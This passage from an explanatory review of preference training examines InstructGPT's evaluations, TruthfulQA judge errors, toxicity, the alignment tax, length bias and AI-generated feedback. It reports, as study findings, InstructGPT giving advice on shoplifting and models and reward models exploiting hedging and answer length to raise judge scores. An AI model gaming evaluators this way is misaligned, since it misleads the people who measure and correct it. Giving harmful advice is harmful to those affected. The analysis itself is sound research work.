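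Even the comparison between SFT and PPO doesn't isolate preference data completely. Nearly 90% of the demonstrations answered prompts that contractors had made up, whereas 80% of the rankings and all the reinforcement learning used customer prompts, as did the final test, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on more realistic requests. A fairer comparison would have included an SFT model trained on demonstrations for the 26,584 customer prompts used in the rankings, much as Wu and colleagues had compared the two kinds of data on book passages. On the other hand, Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose which version of the SFT model to test, so the SFT model had already benefited a little from preference data.

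### Other judges, other prompts

Two features of the test could have favoured InstructGPT. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, and customers had written the test prompts for an earlier instruction-following model. People who use GPT-3 write prompts differently. To get baby names, they might start a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and let the model continue it.

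To check for the first problem, OpenAI hired more contractors from the same companies. These contractors had produced no training data and taken no screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so little of what the models had learned was specific to individual labellers.

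For the second problem, the researchers used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The results were much the same, although the PPO-ptx models did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

While collecting training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers "really care about". InstructGPT won even though this change worked against it, since its training data only partly reflected the new standard.

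The training also seemed to carry over to tasks that were rare in the data. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote one mostly in English. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often the model succeeded in other languages, so the examples are only weak evidence that it had learned to follow instructions in general.

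### Invented facts and truthfulness

Labellers checked for invented facts on closed tasks, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, as in a summary. According to Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of these answers and GPT-3 in 41%. The figures in OpenAI's announcement include the SFT models as well. They combine the three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
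|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to closed tasks with invented facts | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22% | 21% | 41% |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's rate of invented facts as 17% instead of 21%, but the SFT models did much better than either figure. Training on demonstrations accounted for the whole reduction, and the later training on preferences reversed part of it. The SFT models may have invented less because the demonstrations were short. Half of those for contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and a model that imitates such brief answers has little room to make things up. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT overall, so preference training raised the win rate but also made invented facts more common.

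Demonstrations also brought most of the improvement in suitability for a customer assistant. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the only measure in the table where most of the improvement appears to come from preference training, and it is also the least reliable.

The paper's introduction says that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA "about twice as often as GPT-3", but its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, explained the discrepancy in 2022. The first version of the paper, from January, had relied on an automatic judge, a GPT-3 model trained to imitate human ratings of truthfulness. When people rated a random sample of the answers, InstructGPT scored lower.

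The automatic judge had learned from earlier models' answers, in which caveats tended to go with true answers. InstructGPT added caveats to a great many answers, whether or not the answers were true. It also wrote long answers that usually mentioned something relevant, which raised its score from the judge for informativeness. As an example of this style, Evans and colleagues described an answer that says it is difficult to be definite because the matter depends on several factors, when those factors don't explain the difficulty.

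The automatic judge was misleading for the smallest model. It scored 29% of InstructGPT's answers as true and informative, compared with 19% of GPT-3's, but human raters found InstructGPT slightly worse. The larger models improved, even on questions that Lin and colleagues had not selected for GPT-3's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues later changed "about twice as often" to "more often" in the conference version. "Small but significant" is therefore the better description, though it doesn't apply to the smallest model, which is the one in the headline comparison.

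The hedging probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began its answer with a disclaimer that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their instruction to labellers to reward expressions of uncertainty. The reward model could have learned to score hedged wording highly even when the answer was obvious. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories, some attributed to unnamed experts, before stating that there was no evidence for any of them.

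### Toxicity, harmful requests and bias

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings, some harmless and some already offensive. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier gave the 175-billion-parameter models these average scores, where higher means more toxic:

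| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and much more toxic when told to be offensive. The training had made it respond more strongly to instructions about tone.

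The SFT model was about as toxic as InstructGPT under the respectful instruction and less toxic in the other two conditions. Human raters also found it the least toxic, but they liked its completions least and thought they continued the openings poorly. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that it may have written very short or degenerate text, which would make toxicity less likely.

InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. It resulted from telling labellers to put helpfulness first, and they left training the model to refuse for later work. By the criteria of Askell and colleagues, preference training had made the model more helpful but, for users with bad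 intentions, less harmless. Nothing in the method itself would have prevented this, though better feedback might have.

For bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two versions and expressed the result as entropy, which is 1 bit when the model has no preference and 0 when it is certain of one version. On the pairs about occupations, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737, so the training had made almost no difference. (A steady preference of 79% to 21% would give about 0.74.)

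With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.696, while GPT-3's rose to 0.796. By this measure, the instruction made InstructGPT more biased and GPT-3 less biased. But entropy doesn't record which version the model prefers, so a model that confidently chose the stereotype half the time and its opposite the other half would score as very biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instruction might simply make the model surer of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypes.

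### The alignment tax and its partial repair

Plain PPO made the models worse at several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues worried about this alignment tax because developers might prefer an unaligned model if it was more capable. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective from reinforcement learning:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x′)]

The first average, marked E, is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before, taken over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second average is over passages x′ from GPT-3's pretraining text, and it is higher when the policy predicts those passages well. The constant γ sets the weight of the second average. When γ is 0, the method is ordinary PPO. In the study, γ was 27.8 and β was 0.02, and training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote.

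The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible ending to a passage. SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about passages, and DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
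| SQuAD, version 2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in pretraining data more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag and reversed most of the loss on SQuAD and translation. It hardly helped on DROP, but most of that loss came from the earlier training on demonstrations rather than from preference training.

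Some of the alignment tax also came from a change in how the models responded, not from lost ability. When the prompt included worked examples, PPO-ptx scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3, and matched GPT-3 on SQuAD. Plain PPO stayed well behind on both, so the examples did not recover all of its lost performance.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores with a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an earlier model. Even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore them, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to the earlier model on those answers and still change on text that never comes up in this training, which the pretraining mix covers directly.

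Mixing in pretraining text also makes the model go back to imitating the web, including its faults. On TruthfulQA, the automatic judge rated 52% of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers true and informative after plain PPO, but 29% after PPO-ptx. The judge is unreliable for these models, but the drop is consistent with the pretraining text bringing misconceptions back. This may also explain why the smallest PPO-ptx model was the exception in the human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the risk and suggested filtering the pretraining text used in the mix.

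### The cost of feedback and of scale

Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Training the largest SFT model took another 4.9, for a total of about 1.8%. Davidson and colleagues put the share lower, at roughly 0.31%.

The 60 petaflop/s-days spent on training with feedback would have covered about 5 billion more tokens of pretraining, on top of GPT-3's 300 billion. Customers would hardly have noticed the difference. Counting only compute, a company that already had GPT-3 gained much more from feedback than it would have from more pretraining.

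The small model's advantage is harder to measure in compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 27 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of what the largest one needed. But its feedback training also relied on a reward model and a value model with 6 billion parameters each. All of this training happens only once, and a small model still needs less compute each time someone uses it.

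None of these figures includes labour. The contractors wrote about 13,000 demonstrations and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained them and answered their questions. Ouyang and colleagues said that collecting the data and running all the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they did not publish the contractors' wages or total pay.

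Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, "right now", spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers wanted. They left that condition out of the conference version, but it matters because feedback lowered scores on several of the academic tests.

The study's results support the conclusion for a company in OpenAI's position in 2022, with a large base model and almost no feedback. The study measured the benefit of going from no rankings to 33,000, which gives little evidence of how much another 33,000 would help. The conclusion is also about alignment training as a whole. Training on demonstrations used only 0.13% as much computing as pretraining and accounted for a good part of the improvement, so the case for spending on preference data is weaker than the case for spending on the whole procedure.

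### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that few people had shaped the models. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi and 17% American. Around three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. They mostly spoke English and were paid to follow instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

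The researchers therefore strongly influenced the outcome, since they also chose the contractors and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers influenced it too, because they supplied most of the prompts for which contractors ranked responses. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, so early users were disproportionately people its staff knew. A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

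The contractors saw each prompt without knowing who had sent it or why, so they had to guess what the person wanted. An answer could match the contractor's guess and still be wrong for the user. The additional contractors hired to check the results also had to guess, and they came from the same two companies. Their agreement shows that the preferences were not limited to the original 40 people, but it doesn't show that patients, schoolchildren or people who speak no English would make the same choices.

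Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their contractors, researchers or customers were the right people to decide. They thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also noted that averaging preferences can be unfair even when the labellers are representative, because a minority's judgement may deserve more weight if an answer mainly affects that group. The study's data could not have supported such a weighting. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so there was no record of where others would have disagreed.

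## Separating preferences from demonstrations, prompts and length

InstructGPT's lead over its own SFT model is only a rough measure of what preference data added, because the two models were trained on different prompts and with different algorithms. A developer might have got part of the same gain from a good prompt, from longer answers, or without human judges. Other experiments have tested these possibilities, mostly one at a time.

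### What a prompt can do

Askell and colleagues gave their base models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before they had designed any tests. The team tried it on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

For the main test, the researchers wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse reply, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. They counted a model as choosing the reply whose probability increased more, relative to its probability without the question, when the question was included. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt and gained more from it. Their harmlessness scores also rose, although the assistant in the prompt never refuses a request.

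Toxicity followed a similar pattern. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity after an offensive opening, and did so much more in models with more than about 12 billion parameters. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, while the two largest wrote better code. A large base model can therefore get some of the benefits of alignment training from a few pages of text, with almost no loss in its other abilities. This fits the 2022 result in which a short prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

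The researchers could also train the prompt's effect into a model by teaching it to make the same predictions without the prompt as it made with it. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it 53% of the time.

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to reach a limit, because a prompted model still imitates some mixture of the text it was trained on. A model prompted to act as a helpful assistant may imply that it can book a flight, since human assistants can. Someone comparing the model's own answers could rate that one lower, whereas a prompt writer would have to anticipate the mistake.

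In their human tests, contractors talked to pairs of prompted models and chose the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in all. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were really equal and blamed the contractors, who had brief instructions and a reason to hurry. If they were right, comparisons from the same contractors would have been a poor way to improve the largest model, because the contractors could not see much of what made it better.

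### Learning from both answers or only the better one

Demonstrations are a more serious alternative to preference data than prompts are. Wu and colleagues had already found that once a model was fairly good, training on comparisons improved it more than training on further demonstrations. Askell and colleagues studied which kinds of task to expect this on. They trained two sets of models on the same pairs of answers. One set learned to imitate the better answer, and the other learned to score it above the worse one, as a reward model does. They then tested how well both sets picked the better answer in new pairs or groups.

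The models that learned from both answers did much better on three tasks that involved degrees of quality: ranking OpenAI's Reddit summaries, choosing the most sensible ending to a description of an event, and deciding which of two situations was more pleasant. Their lead on these tasks tended to grow with model size. On the other six tasks, such as judging whether a Python function passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable, answers were simply right or wrong, and the two kinds of training gave similar results.

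Askell and colleagues found the pattern fairly intuitive. When quality varies by degrees, a model can either imitate only the best examples, which leaves it little to learn from, or imitate many mediocre ones. Imitation doesn't have this problem when all correct answers are equally good.

In this experiment, Askell and colleagues also avoided the bias towards short summaries that weakened a similar test in the 2020 summarisation study. They adjusted the imitation-trained models' probabilities for length, and training on preferences still did far better on the same kind of data.

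However, Askell and colleagues measured how well models rank answers, not how well they write them. They expected writing to improve roughly in proportion once someone used the scores in reinforcement learning, but did not test this. The models trained by imitation also had an advantage on code, since the base models had already been trained on a lot of Python. The division into two kinds of task is partly a judgement. In the test of sensible endings, each question has a single correct ending, and they counted the test as a matter of degree only because the other endings are less sensible rather than impossible.

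### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

An early critic of the summarisation study complained that it combined two separate ideas, collecting preferences and training with reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) separated them with best-of-n sampling, which Stiennon and colleagues had also tried. A reward model picked the best of 16 answers from an SFT model, which was not trained further.

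Kirk and colleagues used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's Reddit posts and comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-16 produced the best summaries, followed by RLHF and then the SFT model on its own. The order was the same for news articles, which none of the summarisation training had covered. On this task, then, comparisons improved the output without any reinforcement learning. Generating 16 answers to deliver one takes a lot of computation, so developers rarely do it for every user. When Kirk and colleagues tested models that follow general instructions, RLHF did better than best-of-16. They did not investigate why, and the summarisation and instruction-following models had not been trained identically.

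The paper's summary is that RLHF "generalises better than SFT to new inputs", but the detailed results are more mixed. RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, but its score did not always fall less when the inputs changed. All three methods lost about the same amount between Reddit posts and news articles. They also lost equal amounts on a varied set of instructions from other sources, although RLHF's lead over SFT grew by about 3.5 points in direct comparisons. RLHF lost much less only on instructions with several steps that build on each other. That result may matter in practice, because users often ask for unexpected things, but it comes from one test of one pair of models.

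The reward model, trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries, transferred well to news summaries. It matched people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% of the time on news, where people also agree with each other less.

Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of summaries, an effect the comparisons alone did not have. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they varied. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning when they came from the RLHF model than from the SFT model. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, a tendency known as mode collapse. Best-of-16 gave at least as much variety across posts as the SFT model, so the reward model cannot be the only cause. A stronger KL penalty, which should have helped, reduced both quality and variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning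 of Large Language Models* also found that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety differently.

#### Which public models had RLHF

Many people formed their first impressions of RLHF from models that had not been trained with it. OpenAI's API offered three instruction-following versions of its largest model, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. According to a table in Zhou and colleagues, only 003 was trained with reinforcement learning, using PPO. The other two used FeedME, a supervised method in which the model imitates both human-written demonstrations and model answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7.

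OpenAI had mentioned the difference in a side note to its 2022 announcement, which called the method behind the public models "similar but slightly different", but few readers noticed. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had attributed odd, repetitive behaviour in 002 to RLHF. The writer had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had pointed out the mistake. When 003 appeared, Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* specifically described it as a "true" RLHF model.

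FeedME still depends on human judgement, because labellers decide which answers the model will imitate, but it doesn't use the rejected answers or reinforcement learning. Comparing 002 with 003 may not isolate the effect of adding those two, because 002 imitated answers from a mix of earlier models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, 002 could have copied their behaviour.

The same problem affects the instruction-following experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Their SFT model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, so the baseline "without preference data" was imitating a model that OpenAI had trained on preferences. The experiment could therefore understate how much preference data contributes.

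### How much of the gain is length

Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their feedback model and their supervised one, but their summaries could not exceed 48 tokens. Chatbot answers can be much longer, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length could explain almost all of the improvement from feedback.

They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, which people compared. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both replies, one of them after being told to be unhelpful.

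"A Long Way to Go" grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the reward before and after PPO within each group. Any improvement that came only from writing longer answers would disappear in this comparison, and on WebGPT 98% of the reward improvement did.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about preferences:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is 1 when the answer has exactly the target length of L tokens, and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. A second check samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest. The win rates in the table are against the SFT model.

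| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on preferences, but the WebGPT results don't fit the explanation that the judges simply liked long answers. The length formula produced answers of 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary PPO, and they won nearly as often. The longest-of-eight answers had 141 tokens and won slightly less than half the time.

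Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Padding and repetition are unlikely under the SFT model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may add relevant detail instead. When they removed the penalty, the length formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. So the answers may have improved without the use of preference data.

The reward models had learned little besides length. The one for WebGPT matched people's choices 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that the better answer was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one, this fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. The Stack reward model kept more of its accuracy, which fell from 70% to 61.9%. Another change to the training halved the correlation between score and length on WebGPT with no loss of accuracy, so a reward model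 does not have to rely on length as heavily as these did.

These results are more a warning about win rates than a general estimate of what preferences contribute. Only one of the three datasets contained direct human comparisons, and the judges were 12 simulated annotators, which may themselves have favoured longer outputs. OpenAI supervised its labellers for the summarisation study far more closely, and length accounted for a smaller share of the gain there.

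Human ratings in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) also suggest that the answer depends on the data. On Reddit summaries and helpful conversations, the feedback-trained models still beat the SFT model after a correction for length. With a third source of preferences, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, there was no meaningful improvement after the correction.

Automatic evaluations have since tried to correct for length. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, and a developer could raise a model's score just by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a corrected version. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, this version fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the identity of the model being tested and the difference in length, then uses it to estimate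 a win rate with the effect of length removed. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes between their answers. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, so the public's votes depended less on length than the automatic judge's choices did.

Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on whether it was told to write shorter or longer answers. The correction also doesn't account for other features of style, such as headings or a confident tone. A length-controlled win rate is better evidence than a raw one, but training can still raise it without making answers more useful.

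### Results that change with the algorithm

Studies also differ in how they train models on preferences. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 experiments with the same code on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT trained the models on the reference solutions, while DPO and related methods trained them on pairs of their own attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at two of the sizes.

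| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO, a variant of DPO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO, an online method | 58.0 | not tested |

At 1.5 billion parameters, imitation beat every method that learned from fixed pairs. At 7 billion, it lost to all of them, and SimPO went from last place to first. Testing only one of these sizes would have given a misleading answer about whether preferences beat demonstrations. The 7-billion-parameter models used a kind of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, but at 3 billion this made little difference to the results.

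Much of the reversal seems to come from how the models formatted their answers. The scores count only answers in the expected format. Li reports that reading the answers more leniently would raise SFT's score at 7 billion parameters by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9. That would put them at about 80.3 and 80.9, closing nearly all of the 9-point gap. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one.

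Li also trained DPO and 19 variants of it five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. No variant was significantly better than DPO. One scored four points higher, but with 19 variants tested, a gap that size could easily be chance. On harder mathematics problems, five quite different methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. The exact loss function seems to matter much less than published claims for new ones suggest.

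Li ranks model scale as by far the most important factor, worth about 50 points, compared with roughly 10 for the type of training and 1 for the loss function. That ranking can't settle whether human preferences or scale do more for alignment, because no person judged any of the pairs, the test measured correct arithmetic, and the starting models had already been through Qwen's own instruction training. It does show that a difference between two training methods at one model size is weak evidence of how either performs at another.

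### When a model does the judging

The most direct way to test whether the preferences need to be human is to keep the same pairs of answers and change who judges them. Lee and colleagues did this with Google's PaLM 2 models. The human choices came from OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and conversations collected by Anthropic. For the AI version, the largest PaLM 2 model judged the same pairs. It had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning.

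The judging worked as follows:

1. The prompt gives the model the text, two answers and a short description of the task, and asks it to explain its view of their quality.
2. The model then has to name the better answer, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2".
3. They repeat this with the answers in the opposite order and average the results, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.
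4. A reward model learns from these probabilities, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

People then judged the finished policies, which used the smallest PaLM 2. The table gives the win rates.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

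None of the differences between AI and human feedback in this table is statistically significant. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, where raters judged 88% of replies harmless, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the SFT model. Training on both AI and human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

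Lee and colleagues found that the largest PaLM 2 agreed with people's choices between summaries 78% of the time, and compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the 2020 study. The comparison slightly favors the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the person had been confident.

Larger judges agreed with people more often. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed only 62.7% of the time, but a policy of the same size trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time. In another experiment, the judge replaced the reward model and scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful conversation, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy beat that model 66% of the time.

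#### A very small judge

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went further and used a judge with only 125 million parameters. They split about 100,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons into two parts. The judge learned from the human choices in one part, then made choices for the pairs in the other. They then used DPO to train larger models on the judge's choices and matching models on the human choices for the same pairs.

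A separate reward model scored the results. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 4.84 when trained on the small judge's choices and 4.63 when trained on human choices. Models trained on the small judge's choices also scored slightly higher for policies of up to 13 billion parameters and in three other model families. Training on GPT-4's labels led to a lower score of 4.52. When GPT-4 compared the finished answers directly, it rated those from models trained on the small judge's choices and on human choices about equally good.

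It is safer to say that the small judge matched people than that it exceeded them. The gap between their scores was smaller than the variation in the score from human choices alone, which ranged from 4.37 to 4.74 as Tao and Li changed how they divided the data.

The small judge agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs, so it is surprising that its labels worked at all. When Tao and Li trained only on the pairs where it disagreed with the human choice, the score still rose to 4.01, from 2.23 before any fine-tuning. They argue that the human choices were unreliable, since the scoring model agreed with the small judge on 44% of the disputed pairs. In one, a person had preferred a confused counter-question about vegetables to a reply recommending kale and broccoli.

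That explains why the wrong labels did little harm, but probably not why they helped. On average, the answers the judge chose in these disputes scored slightly lower than the ones it rejected. However, every policy learned to imitate the chosen answers before DPO began, and both answers in each pair are assistant replies. An untrained model would improve a good deal just by learning to write that kind of reply. Much of the gain in this experiment may therefore come from imitation, regardless of who chose the answers.

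### Where a model's preferences come from

One could object that the judges in these results got their preferences from people. This is true of Tao and Li's small model, which learned from human comparisons of the same kind of conversation. Their experiment is about getting more use out of a limited supply of human labels. Their method worked about as well when people had labelled only a sixteenth of the data, or roughly 6,000 pairs.

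The PaLM 2 judge is a harder case. Its developers had not trained it with reinforcement learning on preferences, but people may have influenced its instruction data by deciding what counted as a good answer. People also wrote the judging criteria in its prompt. But the prompt can't have contributed much, since a version with little more than the question of which summary was better already gave 76.1% agreement, compared with 78.0% for the best prompt.

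Most of the judge's standard must then have come from text, and the web is full of people's judgements. Askell and colleagues collected millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using signs such as votes and the removal of vandalism to infer which text people preferred. They trained reward models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on a small number of comparisons for other tasks. With 500 comparisons for the new task, the earlier training on web pairs clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, even when the task had little to do with the websites. Pretraining on ordinary web text exposes a model to much of the same material, though without the explicit pairs.

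So the reply is right that AI feedback contains human preferences, but this does not justify collecting new ones. If a model can learn what people like in a summary from text and instructions, then 64,000 comparisons from trained labellers added little information on that task that a larger model lacked. The base model was not trained to use that information when writing, because next-token prediction teaches a model to recognise a good summary but also to write an average one. Comparisons, whether made by people or models, turn that recognition into a training signal. If judging is easier than writing, as Swamy and colleagues suggest, that would explain how a model could improve by training on its own judgements.

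This argument is strongest for tasks like summaries and everyday conversation, which people discuss widely on the web. Pretraining data is less likely to cover what a particular hospital's patients find clear, or which of two new kinds of mistake a model's own users mind more. A model can also learn the wrong preferences. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, lists biases that researchers have found in model judges. These judges favour answers from their own model family, longer answers and whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order of the answers deals with the order bias, and using a judge from another family can help with the family bias. But to discover such a bias, someone has to compare the model's choices with a standard that doesn't share it, and so far that has usually meant asking people.

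### What developers use now

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons as they did in 2022. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk (Lambert, 2026), describes how their methods have changed. In 2024, developers added stages to the InstructGPT procedure, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software checks whether an answer is correct. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model around large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models and then using them all to teach a single final model.

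Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of computing at Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training's rose from 5% to 55%. On these figures, the leading companies have moved most of their computing away from scaling pretraining, but human preference data was not its main replacement. The estimate doesn't separate out how much of the 55% involves preferences. Computing is also a poor measure of human comparisons, because most of their cost is labour.

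Human comparison is also harder on newer tasks. In one day of training at Microsoft AI, the typical attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A person can compare two summaries of a Reddit post in a few minutes, but comparing two such attempts could take hours. A program can often run the code instead. Song adds that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code, which limits what a reward model can learn from their judgments.

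Many requests still have no answer that software can check. For these, Lambert says, developers now rely heavily on language models as graders. His textbook describes how these models went from choosing between two answers to grading an answer against a rubric, a written list of what the answer should contain. *Constitutional AI* had already replaced many individual human choices with written principles. With a rubric or a principle, a person states a preference once and a model applies it thousands of times. Rubrics and principles are cheaper and easier to inspect than a large set of comparisons, but they cover only what their writers thought of and could put into words.

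Alignment still involves preference training, though the preferences need not come from people. Human judgement is hardest to replace where a biased judge could do serious damage. Lee and colleagues, whose results are among the strongest evidence for AI feedback, wrote that in medicine, law and employment the gold standard should still be human experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies.

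## How the gain changes with model size, pretraining and the amount of feedback

Developers could expect scaling to eventually make human feedback unnecessary if larger models gained less from it than smaller ones, but feedback would become more valuable as models grew if larger models gained more. OpenAI's 2022 result, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model with feedback beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it, fits either case. For example, if a small model scores 50, a large one scores 60, and feedback adds 15 points to either, the small model with feedback beats the large one without it by 65 to 60, even though both would gain the same amount from feedback.

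Economists would call model size and feedback substitutes if feedback adds less to a larger model, and complements if it adds more. To find out which they are, researchers have to give the same feedback training to models of several sizes, and the answer depends on the measure used.

### Ratings at three model sizes

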